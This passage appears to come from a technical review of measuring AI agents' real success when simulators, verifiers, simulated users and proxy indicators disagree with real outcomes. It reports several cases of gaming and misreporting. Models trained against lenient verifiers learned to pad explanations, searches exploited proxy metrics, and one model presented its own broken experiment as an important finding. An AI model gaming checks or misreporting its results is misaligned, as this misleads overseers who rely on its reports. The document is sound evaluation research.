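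$$\hat{G} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - g_i),$$

where $p$ is the simulated outcome and $g$ the real one.

Suppose 80% of 1,000 plans succeed in simulation. The evaluator picks 100 of the 1,000 at random and executes them in the real world. The simulator predicts 82 successes among these, and 61 occur. It therefore overestimated success by 21 percentage points, and the corrected estimate for all the plans is 80 − 21 = 59%. The real trials alone would have given 61%, which is higher because the 100 plans did slightly better than average in simulation.

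The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{p-g}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_p}{M},$$

where $\sigma^2_{p-g}$ is the variance of the simulator's error from plan to plan and $\sigma^2_p$ is the variance of the simulated outcomes. The interval depends mainly on how much the error varies. A simulator that is wrong by the same amount on every plan would need only one real trial to correct it, however large its error.

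In the example, the best case is that all 61 real successes are among the 82 that the simulator predicted. The error variance is then 0.21 − 0.21² = 0.166, and the interval is ±8.4 points, compared with ±9.6 from the 100 real trials alone. Reaching ±8.4 without the simulator would take about 131 real trials. More simulation hardly helps, since even a million simulated plans would only narrow the interval to ±8.0. If the simulator also rejected three plans that succeeded, so that 24 of its 82 predicted successes failed, the error variance rises to 0.226 and the advantage disappears. (The formula treats the 100 plans as a separate sample. When they are part of the 1,000, as here, it slightly overstates the uncertainty.)

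Badithela and colleagues found similar savings with a real robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. They recreated each real trial in a physics simulator and averaged the simulated result over slightly different starting positions, which made it better at predicting the real result. For one robot policy, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72. With 60 real results and 700 additional simulations, the interval was 14% narrower than with the real results alone, a saving of more than 25% in real trials. For another policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was more than 20%.

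In a third test, the correlation between simulated and real results was about −0.05, and the simulations did not reduce the number of real trials needed. The simulator's error varied more than the real results did, so correcting for it added noise. A small pilot with paired trials can reveal this problem before anyone builds thousands of simulated scenes.

### Why corrections do not carry over

The correction of 21 points is valid only for plans like the 100 that the evaluator executed. In the method's basic form, the executed and simulated plans must come from the same distribution. A larger search breaks this condition because it selects a different kind of plan.

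In an earlier example, the simulator overestimated success by 8 points for single plans and by 31 points for the best of 16. Subtracting only 8 points from the 91% predicted at N = 16 would give 83%, well above the 60% achieved. Using the 31-point correction on single plans would lower their predicted 62% to 31%, when 54% succeeded.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that reweighting the real trials can fix such a mismatch if the evaluator knows how the two distributions differ. The weights are known for best-of-N selection, where they equal the factor $Nu^{N-1}$ from the earlier formula for keeping the top score. At N = 16, though, nearly all the weight falls on the few executed plans with the highest scores, so 100 randomly drawn plans provide roughly as much information as 12 selected ones. At N = 64, they provide only as much as about three. Executing the selected plans at each budget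 usually takes fewer trials.

Corrections can also fail when they are applied to a different agent. Evaluators often measure a judge's error rates once, on a labelled sample, and use them to correct the judged success rate of every agent. Suppose the judge accepts 85% of successful runs and 10% of failed ones in that sample. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time, the judge accepts 55% of its runs, and the correction, (55 − 10)/(85 − 10), recovers the 60%. Another agent also succeeds 60% of the time but takes longer over each task. If the judge accepts only 60% of this agent's successful runs, and still 10% of its failed ones, it accepts 40% of its runs overall, and the corrected figure is also 40%.

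Differences of this kind occur in practice. In the analysis of web agents cited by Ameur and colleagues, the three judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest, although length may not be the only cause. In a simulated benchmark with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that correcting scores with fixed error rates left a bias of up to 24.5 points, and the corrected scores never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Checking the real outcome of a random sample of each agent's runs kept the bias below 0.3 points.

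Measuring the judge's error rates separately for different kinds of run is less efficient than checking a random sample of the agent's own runs. When Ameur and colleagues divided runs into 48 kinds by length, type of task and use of tools, even 4,800 labelled runs left an average error of 7.7 points, because some kinds had too few examples. Checking a random 12% of the agent's own runs left an error of about 2 points.

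*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes testing whether an existing correction still works for a new agent by collecting a few real outcomes from that agent and checking whether the average error after correction is zero. In its experiments, the correction failed for an agent that gave deliberately unhelpful answers, whose corrected scores were still 0.31 too high. The remedy is to refit the correction with real outcomes from that agent. The test is especially important when a model grades its own work, since the model may favour its own style.

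### Auditing a verifier before any search

An evaluator can look for a verifier's weaknesses before an agent searches against it. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues tested such an audit in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), using a task for which they could calculate the true score exactly. A language model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action by naming the relevant features of the situation, such as the tool or the user's role. The rules covered 124,416 situations, and a program could work out every minimal set of features that determined the decision. An explanation's true score is higher when it names the features that matter and leaves out the rest.

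The researchers then built faulty verifiers and audited each one on prepared explanations for 60 situations. Some explanations were accurate, and others were incomplete, wrong or padded with irrelevant features. The audit measured selection error, which is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. It also measured the signed gap, which is the verifier's average score minus the true average, so a verifier with a positive gap is optimistic.

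Afterwards, they trained a small language model against each verifier for 150 steps, starting from a true score of 0.73:

| Verifier used in training | Selection error | Scores during training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | Correct | 0.87 (average of two runs) |
| Rewards naming enough features to fix the decision | 0.21 | Too high | 0.67 and 0.64 |
| Rewards naming all features of a minimal set | 0.13 | Too high | 0.69 |
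| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.50 | Too high | 0.71 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.31 | Too low | 0.64 |

The verifiers in the second and third rows did not penalize irrelevant features, so the model learned to name almost everything. In the first of the two runs in the second row, the verifier's score on new situations reached 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.67. A typical explanation from late in training named eight features when three determined the decision. Random misreading did about as much damage, but the reported score also fell, so a developer would have noticed the problem.

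Selection error alone does not predict the damage. The verifier that checked only the decision had the highest selection error, but it soon gave every answer full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore multiply selection error by the share of steps in which scores differed. In their first set of runs, this product predicted the damage well, and optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage at the same value of the product. The researchers fitted this relationship after seeing the results.

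Optimistic verifiers again did more damage when the work was repeated with different software and models. But the verifier in the second row reduced the true score by only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original run, and none of the explanations tested accounted for the difference. The audit can therefore be used to identify a risk, but not to predict how large the loss will be.

These experiments trained a model instead of searching over candidates, so the audit only partly applies to search. Selection error is the chance of picking the worse of two different candidates, which makes it a poor guide to results at large N. In Wahi's example with five possible outputs, the scorer prefers the worse output in only 6% of pairs, yet picking the best of 256 gave a worse result than a single draw. An audit for a wide search needs many candidates from the very top of the score range. It also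 depends on which errors its designers anticipated. Arunkumar and colleagues had included padded explanations among their test cases, but a search may find an error that nobody thought of.

### When a better agent makes a good verifier look bad

Repeating an audit after each change to the agent can mislead developers. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied verifiers that each check one condition of a task. In the Lisbon case, one verifier might check the budget and another the arrival time. Developers could monitor the budget verifier by comparing its scores with the overall success of the agent's latest trips, and retrain the verifier when the two agree less.

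A common measure of this match is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Let $q$ be the share of failed trips that were within budget and failed for another reason. Then

$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}.$$

$A_{\text{own}}$ measures how well the verifier separates successful trips from those over budget, which is the task it was built for. $A_{\text{cross}}$ measures how well it separates successful trips from those that were within budget but failed for other reasons. A perfect budget verifier gives every trip within budget the same score, so its $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 0.5 and its AUC is $1 - q/2$, where $q$ is the share of failed trips that are within budget. If $q$ is 20%, the AUC is 0.90. If the agent learns to stay within budget and $q$ rises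 to 95%, the AUC falls to 0.525, even though the verifier still checks the budget perfectly.

Cieślak and Łubiński observed this with verifiers that were exact by construction. After training improved the agent, one verifier's AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.52 on an engine-design task. On GSM8K, where the condition was the answer's format, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.52.

A worse verifier can even score higher on the audit. Suppose a second budget verifier is less accurate ($A_{\text{own}} = 0.9$) but happens to give lower scores to late arrivals ($A_{\text{cross}} = 0.7$). Its AUC is higher than the perfect verifier's when more than a third of failed trips are within budget. When 95% are within budget, its AUC is 0.71 and the perfect verifier's is 0.525.

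Cieślak and Łubiński tested what happens when developers act on such an audit, using a task in which language models design programs that process heart recordings. The verifier checked whether a program stayed within limits on time and memory. They retrained the verifier on the improved agent's outputs, labelled by overall success, and repeated this for two language models and two types of verifier. On outputs from before the agent improved, the verifier's AUC for predicting whether programs stayed within the limits fell from 1.00 to between 0.52 and 0.91. When the retrained verifier filtered candidates in a best-of-16 search, the share of selected programs that broke the limits rose by 1 to 6 points, and overall success fell by 2 to 6 points.

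Correct labels did not always prevent the damage. The improved agent rarely broke the limits, so its outputs contained few of the failures that the verifier had to recognize. With labels for the limits instead of overall success, the AUC still fell to 0.77 in one of the four settings. Adding older outputs that contained such failures kept it at 1.00 in all four. Five of the six predictions that Cieślak and Łubiński had registered for this experiment held. The sixth failed because retraining did not clearly improve the monitored AUC for one of the language models, although that AUC had prompted the retraining.

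The repeated check therefore needs two sets of data. $G_N$ has to come from plans that the current agent's search selects, since those are what the agent will carry out. The test of the verifier has to include enough failures of the kind the verifier is meant to catch, even if the current agent seldom produces them. If 95% of failures have another cause, finding 50 relevant ones among new outputs means labelling about 1,000 failures. Keeping failures from earlier versions of the agent avoids most of that labelling, provided that the new agent's rare failures still resemble the old ones.

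## What can stand in for real outcomes when tasks are open-ended?

When no decisive check exists, evaluators can use people's judgement of the finished work, small real deployments or early signs of later success. These substitutes reveal errors that a simulator or test suite misses, but they cost more, and people often disagree about what counts as success. In customer-service tests, customers' judgements differed from the results of an automatic check on almost half of the conversations. A search can also exploit any substitute used to select its plans.

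### Why an outcome may be missing

Some tasks have no agreed test of success. If the traveller asks for "a pleasant trip to Lisbon" instead of naming a budget and an arrival time, two sensible people can grade the same booking differently, and grading more bookings won't settle their disagreement.

Some results arrive too late to be useful for judging a current model. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a blogger asked Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales representatives which park and water projects local governments are planning. The full year's earnings won't be known until the year is over, and by then newer models will probably have replaced this one.

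A log contains outcomes only for plans that someone carried out, so nobody will ever learn what the other 21 ideas would have earned. The Diplomacy rules engine can compute the results of orders that nobody gave, but no such engine exists for new businesses.

Some actions also change the world in ways that prevent a second attempt. ShellBench tests agents on everyday tasks in an environment of emails, calendars and receipts. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* reports that in one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases. The researchers could run every task three times under identical conditions. On a live bank account, the first payment changes the balance, so a second plan can't start from the same state. An evaluator can stop the agent just before it pays and have a person inspect the payment. This catches a wrong amount, but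 not problems that only appear after the payment.

### Customers played by people and by language models

τ-bench is a benchmark of airline and retail customer service. The agent looks up orders, changes bookings and follows company policy while a language model plays the customer. An automatic check then compares the final database with the expected one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer instead. They held three conversations for each of 165 tasks with an agent built on GPT-5.2. For comparison, 31 language models played the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

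By the automatic check, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. This 14-point difference is the largest of 31, so luck probably inflated it, but with three runs per task luck would explain only about 4 points. The agent also succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models as customers than with people. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following complicated role-play instructions, not to greater realism.

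The simulated customers made the agent's work easier. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. The human participant typed little more than a name and postcode, got an error, tried again and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, wrote in full sentences, mentioned without being asked that it did not remember the order number, and needed three turns. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

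A simulated user that behaves more like a human does not necessarily give more accurate success rates. The researchers sorted tasks into five groups by difficulty and averaged the differences between simulated and human success rates. The average difference was 9.6 points for GPT-4o and 17.2 for GPT-5.1, compared with 8.1 between different groups of human participants. GPT-4o therefore predicted outcomes almost as well as another group of people would have, although it wrote very differently from people. In a small test with 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, hesitate and push back. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its error grew from 18 to 29 points.

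The 14-point difference is not quite a success gap as defined earlier, because the agent held new conversations with people instead of replaying those from the simulation. A replay would make little sense, since the agent's next scripted message no longer fits once a real customer answers differently from the simulated one.

### When the customer and the check disagree

After each conversation, the participants reported whether the agent had completed their task. They reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check, and failure or partial success in 33% of those that passed.

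Suppose the 63.6% success rate applies to the same conversations, and customers regarded the remaining 67% of the passes as successes. Then, out of every 100 conversations, about 64 pass the check and customers regard about 68 as successes. The totals are close, but the two verdicts differ in 47 conversations, compared with 45 for two unrelated verdicts with the same totals.

Customers were satisfied with 67% of the conversations that passed the check and 68% of all conversations, so a search that used the check to select conversations would not improve customer satisfaction. An evaluator who compared only the check's average with the customers' average would miss this and conclude that the check was a good substitute for the customers' opinion. The 67% figure pools different tasks, so the check might still help choose between attempts at the same task.

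Neither verdict is clearly right. The check requires an exact database state, so it can fail an agent that solved the problem in another valid way. It also passes correct refusals. When participants reported that company policy had kept the agent from completing the task and that the agent had explained this clearly, the conversation passed 81% of the time. Participants had no list of the correct database changes, so they could miss a wrong refund. They were also playing a role and had no money at stake. A shop that wants correct records and a customer who wants a problem solved may need separate measures of success.

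GPT-5.1, used as a judge, did not reproduce the customers' opinions either. On the same survey, it rated the agent as more human-like than the customers did, by 55% of the scale's range. It also gave much higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for task completion.

### Errors in both directions

A simulated customer can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then selected 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five, and had people from four countries play the customer.

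With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of tasks, close to its 50% average with simulated customers, which the selection of tasks guarantees. But within individual difficulty levels, the two success rates differed by 15 points on average. With people, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had never solved with simulated customers, and only 39% of the time, rather than 60%, on tasks it had solved in three of five simulated runs.

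Some of the underestimate on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers chose them. If the agent solves a task in 30% of simulated runs, it has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, and the study would then record its simulated success rate as zero. Running the simulation again on the selected tasks would show how much of the underestimate remains. Selection can't easily explain the overestimate on moderate tasks. The average success rate on all the retail tasks was about 68%, so the agent would tend to do slightly better in new runs of tasks selected for a rate of 60%. But each difficulty level contains only three tasks, so one unusual task can change a level's result considerably.

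The measured gap also depends on which people and which simulator the evaluator chooses. Among participants in the United States, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7 as the simulated customer, the same agent's success rate rose from 67% to 76% on the full set of retail tasks.

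Neither Seshadri and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues varied the amount of search. Their results show a gap between simulated and real customers, but they don't show whether it grows when an agent tries more options. An evaluator could measure this by having the agent draft N replies at each turn and choose the one that works best on a simulated customer, then testing the agent with people at N = 1 and N = 8. The gap may well grow, because the search would favour replies that work only when customers volunteer every detail.

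### Experts who grade the finished work

For a research article or a graphic, an evaluator can ask people who do such work to grade the result. The research organisation Epoch AI did this with 11 tasks from its own staff, including designing graphics and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each attempted every task once, without help and with about as much context as a new employee.

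In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. Epoch would still have rejected or revised the work on every task, so an evaluator can't treat the 65% as a success rate or subtract it from a predicted chance of acceptance.

Expert graders can find errors that are hard to write a test for. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A grader who read only the conclusions could easily have accepted this, so the value of expert grading depends on how much of the work the expert inspects.

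In a second round, Hong (2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*) tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Average scores from different rounds are an imperfect record of progress, since removing tasks that models have mastered lowers the average even if the models haven't changed. Before publishing the first results, for example, Epoch removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

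An agent's work can also be judged against work a client has already paid for. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, which took people 29 hours on average. Professionals judge whether the agent's result is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best model passed on 2.5% of the jobs in October 2025 and 41.3% in November 2026, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026). But no client used the agent's work, so problems that appear only in use remain hidden.

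Experts grading complex work agree with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agrees with them 66% of the time, according to *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, a set of anonymous notes. If every verdict is either right or wrong, and experts err equally often and independently, 71% agreement means that each is wrong about 18% of the time. A majority of three would be wrong about 8% of the time but would cost three times as much. However, experts, like language-model judges, may all overrate polished work, so the experts whose grades count as achieved success should not also choose the drafts.

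### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Software maintainers apply standards that tests don't cover. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR compared maintainers' judgements with test results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by five models and decided whether they would accept each one into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

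The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every model's approval rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted approval rates were 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rates, compared with 35 points lower before the adjustment.

The adjustment is uncertain because a rate of 68% from 47 patches has a 95% interval of about ±13 points, which METR's error bars do not include. Over that interval, the adjusted difference ranges from about 16 to 30 points, around the estimate of 24. So the maintainers were clearly stricter than the tests, but it is hard to say by how much.

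Only part of the difference comes from false positives, meaning patches that passed the tests but did not fix the problem or broke other code. Maintainers rejected other patches because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. An evaluator who wants to know whether a search exploited the tests should count the false positives separately, while one who wants to know how many patches are ready to use should count all the rejections.

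The models had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas human contributors usually can. METR thinks better instructions would probably resolve many of the complaints. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old.

Maintainers are expensive reviewers, but they only need to review a random sample of patches. Prediction-powered inference can then use their decisions to correct the test results for all patches. If an agent learns from those decisions, it may mainly learn to write code that looks tidy, so the evaluator will need reviewers who also check what the code does.

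### A simulated shop and a real one

A small deployment exposes an agent to situations that the designers of a simulation did not think of. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent had to manage stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy.

The agent lost money, and Anthropic reports that employees talked it into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a similar business, leading models earned thousands of dollars on average, compared with $844 for a human baseline, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

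These results do not measure a success gap, because the simulated profits came from models such as Grok 4 and the real losses from Claude Sonnet 3.7. Measuring the gap would require running the same agent, with the same instructions, in both the simulation and the real shop. The real shop did expose a specific weakness, because customers could bargain with the agent and enjoyed doing so. A simulation whose customers respond only to prices would not expose this weakness, however many times the agent ran it.

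In a second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs used a newer model, gave it customer-tracking software, added a second agent as its manager and opened more shops. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports. Weeks with losses became rare, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2026). Because so much changed at once, the profits can't be credited to any one change.

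The later profits are also not a held-out check, because the developers kept adjusting the system throughout the second phase and the shop's results influenced which version they kept. They could get a held-out check by freezing the system and running it in a new shop. That shop would still be a single trial, and its weeks would not be independent, because a customer who gets a discount on Monday may ask for another on Friday. Repeating the test in ten places would cost far more than running a simulation ten thousand times, so deployments are better for discovering kinds of failure than for measuring how the gap changes with N.

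### Early signs of later success

If a result takes a year, an evaluator can try to predict it from what happens in the first month. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang, 2019) describes how to combine several early indicators into a single prediction of the later outcome, using older cases for which both are known. For the new business, the indicators might be the number of customers who sign up, the share who pay and the number who cancel.

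Write $s$ for the early indicators and $m(s)$ for the share of older businesses with those indicators that went on to succeed. The estimated success rate of $n$ new businesses is then

$$\hat{G} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m(s_i).$$

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. Employment over the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

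The method assumes that the new plans affect the later result only through the indicators, and that the relationship between indicators and results is the same as in the older cases. A search can break both assumptions. Suppose 40% of older businesses with at least 100 customers in the first month reached their yearly target, compared with 10% of the others. An agent that considers one plan per business reaches 100 customers in 30 of 100 cases, so the predicted success rate is 19%.

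Now the agent compares many plans and picks the one with the most expected sign-ups. It reaches 100 customers in 80 cases, and the predicted success rate rises to 34%. If the additional 50 cases came from giving the product away, and those businesses succeed only 10% of the time, the true rate is still 19%. By exploiting the indicator, the search has created a gap of 15 percentage points between predicted and true success. Counting only paying customers would close this loophole, but the agent could still attract customers who cancel after the second month.

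Early indicators take little effort to use once the older data exist. But the evaluator still has to follow some of the selected plans to the end to check whether the indicators predict their final outcomes. Until those results arrive, the estimate relies on past cases in which nobody searched for plans that would do well on the indicators.

### What incomplete outcomes still reveal

An evaluator may know only some of the outcomes, for example because many travellers never report how their trip went. If a share $k$ of the outcomes is known, and a share $s$ of those are successes, then the overall success rate must satisfy

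$$ks \;\le\; G \;\le\; ks + (1-k).$$

The lower limit is the success rate if every unknown outcome was a failure, and the upper limit is the rate if they were all successes. If 40% of the outcomes are known and half of those succeeded, true success lies between 20% and 80%. Adding travellers would narrow this range only if it raised the share who reported back.

Even a range this wide can show that a prediction is wrong. If the simulator predicted that 90% of the trips would succeed, it was too optimistic by at least 10 points, whatever happened to the travellers who never replied. The range is much less useful for measuring the effect of search. Suppose predicted success is 60% at N = 1 and 90% at N = 8, and the evaluator again knows 40% of the outcomes at each budget, half of which are successes. The success gap lies between −20 and 40 points at N = 1 and between 10 and 70 at N = 8, so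 the search-induced gap could be anything from −30 to 90 points.

Assumptions about the unknown trips narrow the range, but the evaluator has to defend them. If between 40% and 60% of those trips succeeded, the overall rate is between 44% and 56%. That assumption would be wrong if travellers with ruined trips were much more or much less likely than others to write in.

Following up a random sample of the missing cases is usually better. Suppose 600 of 1,000 travellers have not replied, and the evaluator calls 60 of them at random. If all 60 answer and 18 had successful trips, the estimate for the whole group is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 38%, with an interval of about ±7 points. If the evaluator can't reach ten of the 60, their unknown outcomes alone leave a range 10 points wide. Calling a few people repeatedly is therefore better than calling many people once.

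Phone calls can't show how rejected plans would have turned out, because those trips never took place. To get some of this data, the developer can have the agent occasionally carry out a plan drawn at random from its candidates. If it does this for one traveller in ten, 1,000 travellers provide about 100 outcomes for randomly chosen plans, enough to estimate their success rate to within about 10 percentage points. With eight candidates per traveller, only about 12 of those outcomes would be for the simulator's second choice, too few to tell whether it would have been better than the first. A random choice also usually gives the traveller a plan that the simulator rated lower, which is easier to justify for a restaurant reservation than for a non-refundable flight.
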